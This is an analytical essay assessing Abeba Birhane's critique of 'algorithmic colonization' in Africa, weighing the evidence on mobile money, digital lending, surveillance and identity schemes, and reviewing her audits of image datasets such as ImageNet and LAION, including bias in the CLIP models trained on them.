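# Abeba Birhane's critique of algorithmic colonization and Western-centred AI agendas

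## What does Birhane mean by the algorithmic colonization of Africa?

Abeba Birhane is an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist who studies how artificial intelligence affects the societies that adopt it. She earned her doctorate at University College Dublin and later founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. Computer scientists know her best for auditing the large image datasets used to train AI models, in which she and her colleagues found racist and misogynistic labels. She uses the term "algorithmic colonization" to argue that Western technology firms are gaining power over African societies similar to that of the old colonial powers. She says they do this for profit, by controlling digital infrastructure, gathering data and influencing public debate rather than by using military force.

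The idea came out of Birhane's disappointment with CyFyAfrica, a technology conference held in Tangier, Morocco, in June 2019 with delegates from more than 65 countries. Birhane, who attended as a doctoral student, recalled in an interview, ETC Group's *Algorithmic Colonisation with Abeba Birhane* (2020), that she had expected a debate about the limits of AI as well as its benefits but heard almost nothing about the limits. After the conference she wrote a blog post and then an essay, *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, which the online magazine Real Life published in July 2019. One of the conference's hosts had invited speakers to write for its own journal, but the journal's editors rejected a version of the essay as too critical. Birhane later gave a workshop talk, *Algorithmic Colonization* (2019), and published a longer article in the law and technology journal SCRIPTed in August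 2020.

The Real Life essay is mostly about Africans. Birhane criticises start-ups such as Printivo in Nigeria and Mydawa in Kenya, the "tech evangelists" on conference panels, and Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning organisation whose upcoming meeting in Nairobi she called typical in its neglect of ethics. Apart from the title, she draws the colonial comparison only once, when discussing the phrase "data mining". Her article a year later focuses on Western monopolies such as Facebook, Google and Uber, and develops the colonial comparison into a theory.

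### The argument in six steps

Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, does not number her argument, but it has six steps:

1. A colonial power takes control of a society's economic, social and political life and reorders it for its own benefit.
2. Technology firms now do something similar by controlling digital infrastructure and data. Profit drives them, where governments drove the older colonizers.
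3. Tools that engineers build around Western values and interests fit African problems badly, because societies differ over what counts as a problem and what counts as solving it.
4. Imported tools stunt local products and leave countries dependent on foreign software.
5. The firms treat people as raw material for data.
6. The people who already have least power suffer most of the harm.

Birhane draws the mechanism behind the second step from Shoshana Zuboff, whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* describes companies that turn human behaviour into a commodity. Zuboff argues that these companies follow a "conquest pattern" with three phases. The invader invents legal measures to justify the invasion, then declares a claim to the territory, then gives the declaration an institutional form that makes it look legitimate. John Naughton's Guardian interview with Zuboff, excerpted in BoffoSocko's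 blog post *'The goal is to automate us'*, describes the last phase more concretely as the founding of a town. Birhane's example is Facebook's 2016 announcement that it would map Africa's population. She argues that the company thereby appointed itself the authority on where Africans live. The announcement fits the declaration phase, but the legal measure is harder to find. Birhane instead points to humanitarian language such as "connecting the unconnected".

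Birhane's main evidence for the third step is a 2019 comparison by Eleanor Black and Robyn Richmond, which does not involve AI. They found that mammography is not an effective way to reduce breast-cancer deaths in sub-Saharan Africa. Patients there are younger on average, many arrive with advanced disease, and treatment is scarce, so examination by hand serves them better. This is a good reason to doubt that medical technology that works in one region will work in another, but it applies to AI only by analogy. Birhane offers no comparable study of an imported AI system.

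Birhane bases the fourth step on one figure, that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses, with local programmers mostly writing add-ons. She took it from a web page by the group Knowledge Commons Brasil. The figure covers software of every kind, and it cannot show whether imports stunted Nigerian software firms or Nigeria imports software because those firms were already weak. Dependence is plausible in either case, but Birhane gives no evidence that imports caused the stunting.

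The fifth step draws on Birhane's own field, embodied cognitive science, which studies people as bodies in a social setting and not as isolated minds. On this view, a person exists only in relation to others and keeps changing, so no program can predict precisely what someone will do. Talk of a "data-rich continent" ready for "mining" therefore wrongly treats people as things and their behaviour as fixed. In the ETC Group interview, she said that a face-recognition system meant to pick out suspicious or trustworthy people would fail even if Ethiopian engineers built it and trained it on Ethiopian faces, because such traits do not show on faces. So switching to local suppliers would not answer this part of her complaint.

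The sixth step has the weakest premise of the six. Birhane writes that much of AI ethics is utilitarian, seeking the best outcome for the greatest number, and so "by definition" never seeks solutions centred on minorities. Day (2022), summarising a reading group's discussion of the 2019 essay, reports that the members with more training in philosophy doubted this. They pointed out that women are half of humanity and have still been oppressed. A utilitarian may also favour a minority when helping it does the most good. The group suggested instead that designers often serve a powerful minority at the expense of most people. With that explanation, Birhane could keep her conclusion without relying on the claim about utilitarianism.

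### What she does not reject, and what she proposes

Birhane objects to "a particular business model", in which large monopolies impose their values and stifle the alternatives. She makes clear that she is not hostile to AI or to everything Western. She writes that good data could improve health care and schooling, and could expose inequalities between men and women in Ethiopia that nobody has yet mapped.

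Birhane's leading example of locally developed technology is a machine-learning model that detects early disease in cassava, a staple root crop. She credits it to "Wayua, a Kenyan researcher and her team", but her source, MIT Technology Review's *The future of AI research is in Africa*, credits Google researchers who had worked with farmers in rural Tanzania. Charity Wayua appears in that article as the head of IBM's research centre in Nairobi, with no part in the cassava work. Google's *AI takes root, helping farmers identify diseased plants*, apparently about the same tool, credits PlantVillage, a Pennsylvania State University project, and the Nigeria-based International Institute of Tropical Agriculture. They built it with Google's free TensorFlow software.

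The slip matters somewhat to the argument, because Birhane chose this tool as a model of what Africa should want, and an American company supplied at least its underlying software. That is consistent with her statement that Western origin doesn't disqualify a tool, but it fits much less well with her talk of an "algorithmic invasion". A Ugandan system would have been a better example. According to Quartz's *The most impactful AI research isn't happening in Silicon Valley*, Ernest Mwebaze of Makerere University was developing Mcrops, which diagnoses cassava disease from a smartphone photograph.

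Birhane proposes AI that starts from the needs of local communities. Before a government or company imports a system, it should ask what the system is for, who gains and who might lose. Developers should consult the people at risk at every stage, from design to policy, and governments should write and enforce safeguards for individual rights. She opposes any single ethical code for the whole world. She also wants young Africans in the field to build programs and databases for their own communities. These demands are sensible but general, and members of the reading group wanted to know which African values she had in mind and which business models work.

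*Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa* (Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues, 2021), which Birhane co-wrote with six others, gives more specific examples. The team interviewed ten African data experts from universities, governments, start-ups and think tanks. They kept only difficulties that came up in at least three interviews and turned them into stories about invented people and countries, partly to protect the interviewees. In one, a European charity surveys a community about its water use, pays each respondent the equivalent of five dollars, and then publishes predictions of where water-borne disease will strike. The findings expose marginalised ethnic groups in the community, even though no individual is named. In another, farmers refuse to share soil data with a doctoral student because an earlier apartheid regime seized land and they fear the government will do so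 again. In a third, a researcher uses a foreign foundation's grant to collect farmers' data and then founds a company based on that data.

The team traces the problems in these stories to unequal power, neglected trust and ignorance of local context. Their proposed remedies include clear legal frameworks and a period in which African researchers can use their data before others get it. Ten interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, and readers cannot check the stories because the characters are composites. Still, the stories show a mechanism that the 2020 article mostly asserts. They also spread the blame more widely, since the student whom the farmers distrust is herself a researcher on the continent.

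### Neighbouring theories

Several writers had made the colonial comparison by 2020, but they disagree about who the colonizer is. In *Digital colonialism*, Kwet argues that it is the United States. He defines digital colonialism as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially, and he says this power comes from owning software, hardware and networks. He compares fibre-optic cables to the railways and ports of earlier colonialism, and server farms to its military bases. He also gives the American state a prominent role, citing the PRISM programme, through which American companies passed user data to the National Security Agency. Birhane cites Kwet's earlier journalism to support her claim that Western firms run much of Africa's digital infrastructure, but she gives the US government a much smaller role.

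Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use "data colonialism" to mean the appropriation of human life itself as a continuous source of data, according to the LSE review of their book *The Costs of Connection*. Their theory covers rich countries too, so it applies to a commuter in London as much as to a trader in Lagos. It explains Birhane's fifth step well but hardly explains her fourth, because dependence on foreign suppliers is a much bigger problem for some countries than for others.

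Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, two of them researchers at the AI company DeepMind, supply a distinction that Birhane's article lacks. Colonialism, in their usage, involved the seizure of territory and direct control of social structures. *Coloniality* is what survives after the colonizers leave: habits of power that still decide whose labour is cheap and whose knowledge counts. They look for it in five places:

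- automated decisions in areas such as policing and welfare
- the low-paid workers who label training data
- the testing of unfinished systems on people with weak legal protection
- the international rules for AI
- development projects

As remedies, they ask AI researchers to question their own assumptions as part of technical work, learn from people outside the centres of power, and help build new political communities.

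### Is it colonialism?

The obvious objection to the word "colonization" is that nobody has been conquered. Birhane grants that brute force is absent, and African states are legally sovereign. How serious the objection is depends on how colonialism is defined. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, starts from a standard definition, in which colonialism combines domination, cultural imposition and exploitation, none of which strictly requires soldiers. If seizing territory is essential to colonialism, then Birhane is describing coloniality, and her argument would lose little by using that word.

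The difference still matters, though, because a sovereign state can sometimes refuse rules that a colony would have had to accept. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on international data flows. Mohamed and colleagues rightly present this as a case of rules that neglected poorer countries' interests, but it also shows that three governments were able to refuse. Refusing is harder when a country's offices and schools already run on foreign products. Kwet reports that Microsoft fought Peru's attempt to stop using its software and tried to keep African governments from adopting the free operating system Linux. A country can be formally sovereign and still dependent in practice, and Birhane's case is much stronger on dependence than on sovereignty.

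Others may ask why ordinary capitalism is not explanation enough, since firms everywhere seek profit and monopolies abuse their position. Couldry and Mejias (2022) answer that capitalism grew out of colonial history, because the resources European empires amassed fuelled industrial growth. Their *Making data colonialism liveable* adds that only a colonial frame captures the subjection of people and the claim to superior knowledge, which colonizers once made for Western reason and companies now make for big data. The second argument is stronger here, because a common origin does not make every later business practice colonial, while Birhane objects to Facebook's map for the company's claim to know a population better than it knows itself.

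Her contrast between states and firms is more vulnerable. A reviewer in New Frame complained that the theory in Zuboff's book needs more analysis of the state and its police, and this objection also applies to Birhane's account. She mentions that Zimbabwe's government was getting face-recognition technology from China, a case where the supplier is not Western and the customer is an African state with its own reasons for watching its citizens. She does write that the line between corporate and political power is "fuzzy" and that the two depend on each other. This is fair, but it retracts much of the second step of her argument. Couldry and Mejias avoid half of the difficulty by counting China among the powers that practise data colonialism.

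A related worry concerns Africans' own choices. Members of the reading group offered M-Pesa, the Kenyan service that lets people send money by phone without a bank account, as a counterexample to Birhane's scepticism. According to Day, they credited such services with letting people receive salaries. Osman Siddiqi, who runs the company Acclimate, makes a broader complaint in *Africa's Ambitious Machines*, though he is answering a writer who thinks Africa is unready for AI, not Birhane. He accepts that infrastructure and computing power are short and that control over data is at risk, but he thinks the most significant gap is in our collective understanding of what AI is and what is possible. He might point to institutions that existed before Birhane wrote, such as Deep Learning Indaba, which had chapters in 27 of Africa's 54 countries by 2019, according to MIT Technology Review.

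Birhane can answer that she never denied Africans a choice. Her 2019 essay criticises African start-ups and names two of them, which would make little sense if the people running them had no choice. Both versions end by asking young Africans to decide what they want from AI. She also told ETC Group that many people on the continent were already writing sharply about technology's harms. The objection is stronger for users. In the 2020 article, she insists that people are "active meaning seekers", but no borrower or farmer in it explains why they took up a product. Without their accounts, it is hard to distinguish exploitation from a poor bargain that was still better than the alternatives, or to know how many people would call it a good bargain.

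Another problem is that Birhane writes about all of Africa but draws her cases from about half a dozen countries, among them Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Ethiopia, and none from francophone West or Central Africa. She appeals to "communal values" that unite the continent, although she remarked a month later that it has 54 distinct countries. The reading group wanted more on disagreements among Africans. Mohamed and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the approach, warn that theories of this kind can reduce real lives to "West and the rest". The best reply is again the 2021 paper, in which Abebe, Birhane and colleagues criticise people who treat Africa as a monolith or every dispute over data as one between North and South. That criticism should apply to Birhane's earlier article as well. Different people control a loan app run from California, a private camera network in Johannesburg and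 a Chinese system in Harare, and a Zimbabwean who wants the cameras removed has to start with her own government.

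## Do her African cases support the argument?

Some of the cases in Birhane's 2020 article fit her thesis better than others. Facebook's population map and the lending apps run from California fit well, since both involve Western companies acting on Africans from a distance. Safaricom, her other example from finance, is a Kenyan phone company whose largest shareholder was a British one. In the surveillance and identity cases, a South African firm or an African government runs the system. Researchers have studied lending most closely, and their results support her claims about how lenders treat customers more than her claims about how the loans affect them.

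### Facebook's map

In 2016, Facebook announced that it would map most of Africa by running image-recognition software over satellite photographs and combining the results with population data. Birhane, relying on a Medium article by Faine Greenwood, objected that Facebook had made itself the authority on where Africans live and was treating them as a source of data and profit.

Birhane's complaint about data and profit is weak. Satellite photographs of buildings show roughly where people live, but not who they are or what they buy, and she does not explain how Facebook would make money from the maps. Facebook also gave the finished maps away, and aid agencies have used them to plan vaccination campaigns.

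Her objection about authority is stronger, because Facebook chose the method and decides whether to keep the maps up to date. If the project reached the last of Zuboff's three phases, in which a claim gains institutional backing, aid agencies provided much of that backing by relying on the maps. But nobody had to use the maps, and Birhane names no African census office that lost authority because of them.

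### Mobile payments and mobile loans

The article gives more space to digital credit than to the map. Birhane argues that financial technology in Africa profits from keeping the poor in perpetual debt. She quotes the economist Milford Bateman, who wrote that the microcredit industry there exists "for no other reason than to extract value from the poorest communities". Her figures are for Safaricom, which made a profit of US$620 million in 2019. Britain's Vodafone controlled 40% of the company, the Kenyan state owned 35%, and investors, mainly foreign, held the rest. She took these figures from *The Curious Case of M-Pesa's Miraculous Poverty Reduction Powers*, a 2019 blog post by Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere.

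Safaricom's total profit includes earnings from calls and mobile data, so it doesn't show what anyone earned from loans. The Kenyan state was also a large shareholder. If Safaricom had paid out the whole US$620 million, as Birhane implies, the government would have received about US$217 million and Vodafone about US$248 million.

The figures also don't distinguish M-Pesa, which moves money between phones, from M-Shwari, which runs on top of it and makes loans. According to Bateman and his co-authors, the British government gave Vodafone £1 million to develop what became M-Pesa, and its backers expected it to specialise in microcredit. Customers were more interested in sending money, so it became a money-transfer service instead.

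In the best-known estimate of M-Pesa's benefits, published in 2016 in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money*, Suri and Jack calculated that it had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, 2% of the total, out of extreme poverty (less than US$1.25 a day per person). They first surveyed 3,000 households in 2008 and returned to them until 2014. They compared households that gained many M-Pesa agents, who take deposits and pay out cash, within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010 with households that gained few. They chose this over comparing users with non-users because people who sign up for a service probably differ from people who don't. Among households headed by women, those that gained six agents consumed about 18.5% more per person than those that gained none.

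Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere, in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, raised six objections:

- Many of the small businesses that M-Pesa encouraged would soon have failed.
- New traders take customers from existing ones.
- Suri and Jack did not count rising debts.
- Most of the profits go to foreign shareholders.
- People with richer relatives gain more from easy transfers.
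- The study had no control group, and agents may simply have set up where people were already prosperous.

The last objection is partly mistaken, because the households that gained few agents serve as the comparison group. Suri and Jack also checked that early growth in agents did not follow households' earlier spending, and they left out growth after 2010 because companies might have chosen later locations more strategically. The point about existing traders is also somewhat weaker than it appears. Suri and Jack measured how close people lived to agents, whether or not those people used M-Pesa, so their sample should include some of the traders who lost customers.

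Other weaknesses are harder to answer. Outside Nairobi, 35% of households had dropped out of the survey by 2014, and the researchers had stopped surveying Nairobi altogether. Suri and Jack also found an average gain in the level of consumption in 2014, but when they looked at the change since 2008, only households headed by women had gained. The figure of 194,000 is therefore shaky, though there is a reasonable case that mobile payments helped many women. Bateman and colleagues are also right that debt is missing, and studies of M-Shwari and similar loans are more useful on that subject.

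### What the loans do to borrowers

M-Shwari lends for 30 days at a fee of 7.5%, or about 90% a year. The Commercial Bank of Africa, which launched it with Safaricom in 2012, gives each new customer a credit score and lends only to those above a cutoff. Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri (2019), in *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks*, compared customers just above the cutoff with those just below it, who were otherwise much alike. Nearly two years after they opened their accounts, 68% of those below the cutoff reported cutting some expense after a misfortune such as an illness or a lost job. The share was 6.3 percentage points lower among those who had qualified for loans. The researchers found no meaningful effect on savings or assets, which is unsurprising given that the average loan was less than five dollars.

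Their results also bear on Birhane's claim that Western-led digital finance harms older, local ways of borrowing. They found no sign that M-Shwari loans replaced informal ones. Only 6% of the people they surveyed had borrowed in the previous two years from a rotating savings group, whose members take turns receiving the pooled money.

Birhane's best support comes from Malawi, where the phone company Airtel offers a loan called Kutchova, usually a few dollars for 15 days at a 10% fee. In *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, Brailovskaya, Dupas and Robinson (2023) compared people on either side of a credit-score cutoff. Access to the loans raised the share who were satisfied with their finances by 12 percentage points, from 55%. The researchers found no significant effect on debt or savings, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule one out.

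The same team's account of the fees is much less flattering. Borrowers repaid only 38% of loans in full and on time. Airtel's published terms gave a late fee of 2.5%, but the company charged 12.5%, and another 10% after a further 15 days. The researchers discovered this only when they obtained Airtel's loan records. Surprisingly many borrowers paid the late fee even though they had money in their accounts when the loan was due. The team says in a footnote that customers who pay late are the most profitable, and that future credit scoring would presumably take this into account.

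This is close to Birhane's description of a lender that earns more when its customers struggle. Better information did not solve the problem either. When the researchers gave some customers a 15-minute phone lesson about the costs, those customers borrowed slightly more than others, and their default rate was 1.6 percentage points higher than the control group's 19.7%.

Branch and Tala, the two apps that Birhane names, are a different kind of lender. She objects that they operate in Kenya from headquarters in California, but gives no figures for their prices or their customers' debts. The nearest comparison is an unnamed Nigerian lender that also operates through a smartphone app and uses phone data to decide who gets a loan. It charges 15–22% a month. Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues persuaded the lender to run a randomised trial with 46,937 new applicants, reported in *Instant Loans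 Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022). The lender approved half of them regardless of credit score, unless it suspected fraud, and applied its usual threshold to the rest.

After about three months, automatic approval had raised applicants' well-being by 0.28 standard deviations, mostly by reducing symptoms of depression. That is a large effect for such small loans. The researchers could rule out large effects, good or bad, on income, spending and the ability to cope with shocks. They also asked borrowers for their views, which Birhane did not do. About 86% called the terms fair, and 94% did not regret borrowing.

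The trial's results are limited evidence because they come from the 1,618 people who answered a text message and completed a phone survey, about 3% of those in the trial. Three quarters of these respondents were men. The lender also charged no late fees, so the trial could not detect the problem that Brailovskaya and colleagues found in Malawi.

None of these teams directly tested the claim about perpetual debt. They followed people for two years at most, and the loans were tiny. The Business Daily headline *Average digital loan jumps to Sh16,341 as more Kenyans borrow* gives an average of about US$125, more than thirty times the average M-Shwari loan in the earlier study. The two figures cover different lenders, but larger loans may affect borrowers quite differently.

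The most recent Kenyan evidence is less favourable to the apps. *Can Digital Financial Services Improve Household Coping Capacity?* (Kirui, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of digital finance using national surveys from 2019, 2021 and 2024. People who saved through mobile banking were 14 percentage points more likely to have emergency savings than similar people who did not. People who borrowed through apps were less likely to have them. This is only a correlation, and people may turn to apps because they lack savings, but it is still a reason for concern about the type of product that Birhane singled out.

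Funding is another reason for caution. Bateman and colleagues suspect that the sponsors of the M-Pesa study, including the Gates Foundation and Financial Sector Deepening Kenya, wanted a favourable result. Financial Sector Deepening Kenya also paid for the M-Shwari study, and Gates Foundation money supported the research in Malawi and Nigeria. But Brailovskaya and colleagues exposed a company's hidden fees even though they needed its cooperation, which researchers protecting the industry would be unlikely to do.

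Hidden fees hurt some people badly even when most borrowers are content, so judging the lenders only by the average borrower would be too generous. But Birhane goes well beyond the evidence when she says the industry is "premised upon" the perpetual debt of the poorest. A small loan in an emergency seems to do modest good, and the Malawian fees are a strong argument for regulation.

### Cameras and identity cards

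The private company Vumacam runs a network of cameras in Johannesburg and stores the video centrally. Birhane argues that its software repeats the logic of apartheid, when the state used passbooks to control where Black people could go. She writes that the people it flags for "unusual behaviour" are mostly Black, and most often manual workers such as builders. This is plausible in a wealthy suburb, where software that has mostly processed footage of residents in cars may flag a labourer on foot. But her evidence is Kwet's 2019 report for Vice, and she does not say how many alerts there were or how many people guards stopped because of them.

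Vumacam is also South African, and Birhane describes a local company and a local history of racial control. The company may use imported cameras or software, which would bring the case closer to her thesis, but she does not trace where they came from.

Birhane warned that the Kenyan government's biometric identity scheme would exclude ethnic and religious minorities, because enrolment required documents such as an identity card or a birth certificate, which these groups had long struggled to get. The exclusion began with paper documents, and the new system threatened to make it worse by tying more of daily life to enrolment. Her source was a New York Times report from January 2020 that Kenya's High Court had delayed the scheme. In October 2021 the court ruled the rollout of the cards unlawful because the government had not first assessed the risks to personal data. The government launched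 a successor, Maisha Namba, in 2023. Birhane's worry about minorities was sound, but Kenyans could challenge the scheme in their own courts.

The facial recognition planned for Harare came from China, and Birhane cites no source for her mention of Kampala. Airtel, whose hidden fees are the best evidence for her view of digital lending, has an Indian parent company. These cases fit quite well with the broader claim that powerful organisations use imported or automated systems on people who have little say, but they do not show that the West is responsible. If Birhane dropped "Western" from the thesis, she would lose some of the colonial comparison but keep nearly all of her examples.

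### Is dependence growing?

Two of the article's weaker examples concern dependence on foreign technology and that technology's fit with local needs. Birhane gives no year for the Nigerian software figure, so readers cannot tell from it whether dependence is rising or falling. Software that read scans better would remove none of the obstacles described in the mammography study. This is a reason to be wary of AI for mammography in sub-Saharan Africa, but it does not show whether AI would be useful for other purposes.

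Safaricom is firmer evidence, and events have moved in the direction Birhane feared. On 30 June 2026, Vodacom, the South African company through which Vodafone holds most of its African business, completed its purchase of another 15% of Safaricom from the Kenyan government and 5% from Vodafone (Vodacom, 2026). According to Vodafone, Vodacom now owns 55%, which gives the two companies control. The Kenyan state keeps 20% (Eastleigh Voice, *Vodacom completes Safaricom acquisition deal delivering Sh244.5 billion to government*), and investors on the Nairobi stock exchange hold the remaining 25%.

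But Kenya's government chose to sell, for KSh204 billion (about €1.36 billion), and its Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to lift an order blocking the deal. Not all of the profit from the 55% will go to Britain, either. Vodafone owned 65.1% of Vodacom after an earlier deal, according to Alliance News' *Vodacom seals acquisition of 55% stake in Vodafone Egypt*. If that is still true, Vodafone's share of Safaricom's dividends is about 36%.

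Kenya has since tightened the "loose regulations" that Birhane criticized. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Licensing of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) reports that the bank had received more than 800 applications from digital lenders since March 2022 and approved 252 of them by July 2026. The bank reviews each applicant's business model, consumer protections, and the fitness of its owners and managers. The number of licensed lenders had reached 281 by October, according to Capital FM's *CBK licenses 29 more digital lenders, taking total to 281* (2026).

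Regulation has not stopped the market from growing. Kenyans owed KSh153.8 billion (about US$1.18 billion) in digital loans in June 2026, twice as much as a year before, according to The Rio Times' *Kenya Digital Loan Book Doubles in a Year* (2026). Some of the increase may be due to newly licensed lenders being added to the count.

It is hard to tell how much of this lending comes from Kenyan-owned companies. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Directory of Digital Credit Providers* (2026) gives each lender's address, but a local office does not prove local ownership. Kenyan ownership would not by itself protect borrowers from hidden fees either. Bateman and colleagues would prefer financial cooperatives and other community-owned institutions, so that the profits stay local. That comes close to what Birhane wants from technology in general, but such institutions would have to grow a great deal,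 since only 5% of people in the M-Shwari study had recently borrowed from a savings and credit cooperative.

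## What did her audits of large datasets find?

Birhane and her colleagues checked what AI developers had put into collections of millions or billions of web images, and found slurs, pornography and racist associations. They gathered this evidence themselves, whereas Birhane took most of her African evidence from journalists and economists. Birhane and her colleagues also claim that larger datasets make these problems worse, but the evidence for that is weaker.

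### How developers build the datasets

An image model learns from pictures paired with text. In the 2010s, researchers often paid people to write the text, which kept datasets fairly small. LAION, a German non-profit, skipped that step when it built LAION-400M in 2021. It started from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a San Francisco non-profit has been collecting since 2011. Many web images carry alt text, a short description that software can read aloud to blind people, and LAION paired each image with its alt text.

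Much alt text describes its image badly, so LAION used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to score how well each text matched its image. CLIP turns the image and the text into two lists of numbers, and the score measures how similar the lists are. LAION discarded every pair that scored below 0.3 and kept about 414 million.

CLIP was also trained on data from the web, and its biases can affect which image-text pairs the filter keeps. In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) used CLIP to score two captions for a photograph of the American astronaut Eileen Collins. The caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, too low to pass LAION's filter, while the one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, which was high enough. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, and it doesn't show how often the filter makes this kind of error.

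Such a dataset is cheap to build but hard to check. LAION estimated that every $5,000 it raised would pay for at least a billion more image-text pairs. Its later English-language dataset, LAION-2B-en, has 2.3 billion pairs and takes 6.2 terabytes just to store. Checking also means looking at the images, and the 2021 team described nausea and headaches from doing so.

Google and OpenAI keep the datasets behind many of their models secret. Outsiders can therefore audit only developers who publish their data, which makes LAION look worse than companies that may have collected similar material. Birhane and her colleagues recognise this and commend LAION for letting others see what such a dataset contains.

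### Tiny Images and ImageNet

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, examined two older collections. The first, 80 Million Tiny Images, came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and held 79 million small pictures labelled with about 76,000 nouns. Its creators took the nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and left the slurs in, so some photographs were labelled with the N-word. Prabhu and Birhane asked the curators to remove the offensive categories. After journalists reported on a draft of the paper, the curators withdrew the whole dataset.

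The second collection, ImageNet, drove much of the progress in computer vision during the 2010s. Prabhu and Birhane audited its best-known part, about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Face-detection software found people in 83,436 of the images. They then used a nudity detector to choose five categories, including bikini, miniskirt and brassiere, and searched those by hand. They found 62 images that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or were taken by voyeurs who photographed women on beaches or up their skirts.

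That is about 0.005% of the images, but the harm to the women pictured doesn't depend on the percentage. With a commercial face-search engine, the researchers could easily identify some of the women, including teachers and professors, and a blackmailer could do the same. The paper added less about ImageNet's labels, because the dataset's curators had already marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories of people as potentially offensive and planned to remove them.

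### Pornography in LAION-400M

In September 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe typed ordinary words into a search page for LAION-400M. Searches for "mummy", "aunty", "Latina", "Asian" and "Nigerian" all returned pornography, and some of the images the researchers found showed rape.

The search page relied on CLIP, which might have favoured such pictures even if they were rare, so the team also searched the captions directly. The word "desi", which refers to South Asian people and culture, appeared in 34,516 captions, and 34.1% of those entries had a sexual term in the caption or web address. The figure was 28.2% for "Latina" and 16.4% for "nun". LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the images in the whole dataset were unsafe.

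The team's percentages are probably too high. They counted every entry that contained one of seven strings of letters, including "hot" and "sex". If their search matched parts of words, as a simple string search does, it would also have counted entries containing "photo" or "hotel". LAION's own safety tag, which CLIP produced, rated 79% of the flagged "desi" entries as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues treat this as a sign that the tag was unreliable, but the mismatch may be due just as much to their word list. The search results are much harder to dismiss, since those pictures were certainly in the dataset.

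### Does more data bring more hate?

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, compared the captions in LAION-400M with those in LAION-2B-en. They sampled 3.2 million captions from the smaller dataset and 12.8 million from the larger one. A program called pysentimiento gave each caption three scores between 0 and 1, for how likely it was to be hateful, aggressive, or targeted at a particular group. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions that score above a chosen cutoff, usually 0.5:

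Hate Content Rate = 100 × (captions above the cutoff ÷ captions sampled)

The program flagged 0.298% of captions in LAION-400M and 0.344% in the larger LAION-2B-en. The second rate is 0.046 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 15%.

The paper reports a rise of "nearly 12%". This is a conservative figure because the team compared the highest plausible rate for the smaller dataset with the lowest plausible rate for the larger. The program flagged about one caption in 290 as hateful. The 12% is the increase in the flagged rate from the smaller dataset to the larger, though it could be misread as the share of captions that are hateful.

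The Mozilla Foundation (2023), where Birhane was a fellow, announced that companies were "disproportionately scaling" hateful content. This is correct, but the disproportion is modest. The larger dataset has 5.6 times as many image-caption pairs as the smaller one and, at the measured rates, about 6.5 times as many hateful captions (roughly 8 million compared with 1.2 million).

The difference was consistent across the datasets' many files, so it probably wasn't due to chance, but size may not be the cause. LAION also lowered its CLIP cutoff from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset, which let in image-text pairs that matched less well. Birhane and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation. Because the two datasets differ in both size and filtering, comparing them can't establish a "scaling law".

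Classifier error is a bigger problem for the rates themselves than for the comparison between the datasets, as long as mistakes are equally common in both. If the program wrongly flagged one harmless caption in 500, that would add about 0.2 percentage points, more than half of either rate. In one of the team's own examples, the program gave a hate score of 0.902 to a headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants. Many people would call that headline slanted but not hateful.

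### Why filtering the images is not enough

LAION also gave each image a safety score without considering its caption. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, tested the effect of removing every image above LAION's recommended threshold. The share of hateful captions in LAION-2B-en fell from 0.344% to 0.24%, so roughly 70% of them remained. The filter missed them because a harmless picture can have a hateful caption, and the team found inoffensive photographs with captions about sexual violence against women.

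Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering text and images together, but text filters can also do harm. The paper cites research in which hate-speech classifiers flagged tweets in African American English as abusive far more often than other tweets. A filter meant to protect Black people could delete their own writing if it used such a classifier. Birhane and colleagues also warn that filters can erase marginalised languages and identities. They would prefer dataset creators to publish several kinds of raw score and let users choose their own thresholds, since someone training a model to illustrate children's stories needs a stricter threshold than someone generating stock photographs.

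### How the models labelled faces

Hateful captions in training data do not prove that a finished model will be racist, so *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 CLIP-type models, some trained on LAION-400M and others on LAION-2B-en. The test used photographs of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, all with neutral expressions and wearing the same grey T-shirt. Each model had to match every face to one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person.

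Only three of the designs had versions trained on each dataset, so only those can show the effect of more data. The table gives the percentage of men whom each design labelled "criminal" after training on LAION-400M and then on LAION-2B-en. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns, and their number is a rough measure of its size.

| Men | ViT-B-16 (150 million parameters) | ViT-B-32 (151 million) | ViT-L-14 (428 million) |
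|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |

When trained on more data, the two smaller models classified far fewer men as criminals, and the largest classified far more. The paper reports both results, but its increases of "65% and 69%" for Black and Latino men in the largest model are percentage points. The rate for Black men rose about sixfold. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) nevertheless announced that larger datasets make models more likely to classify people of colour as criminals, which was true only of the largest of the three models.

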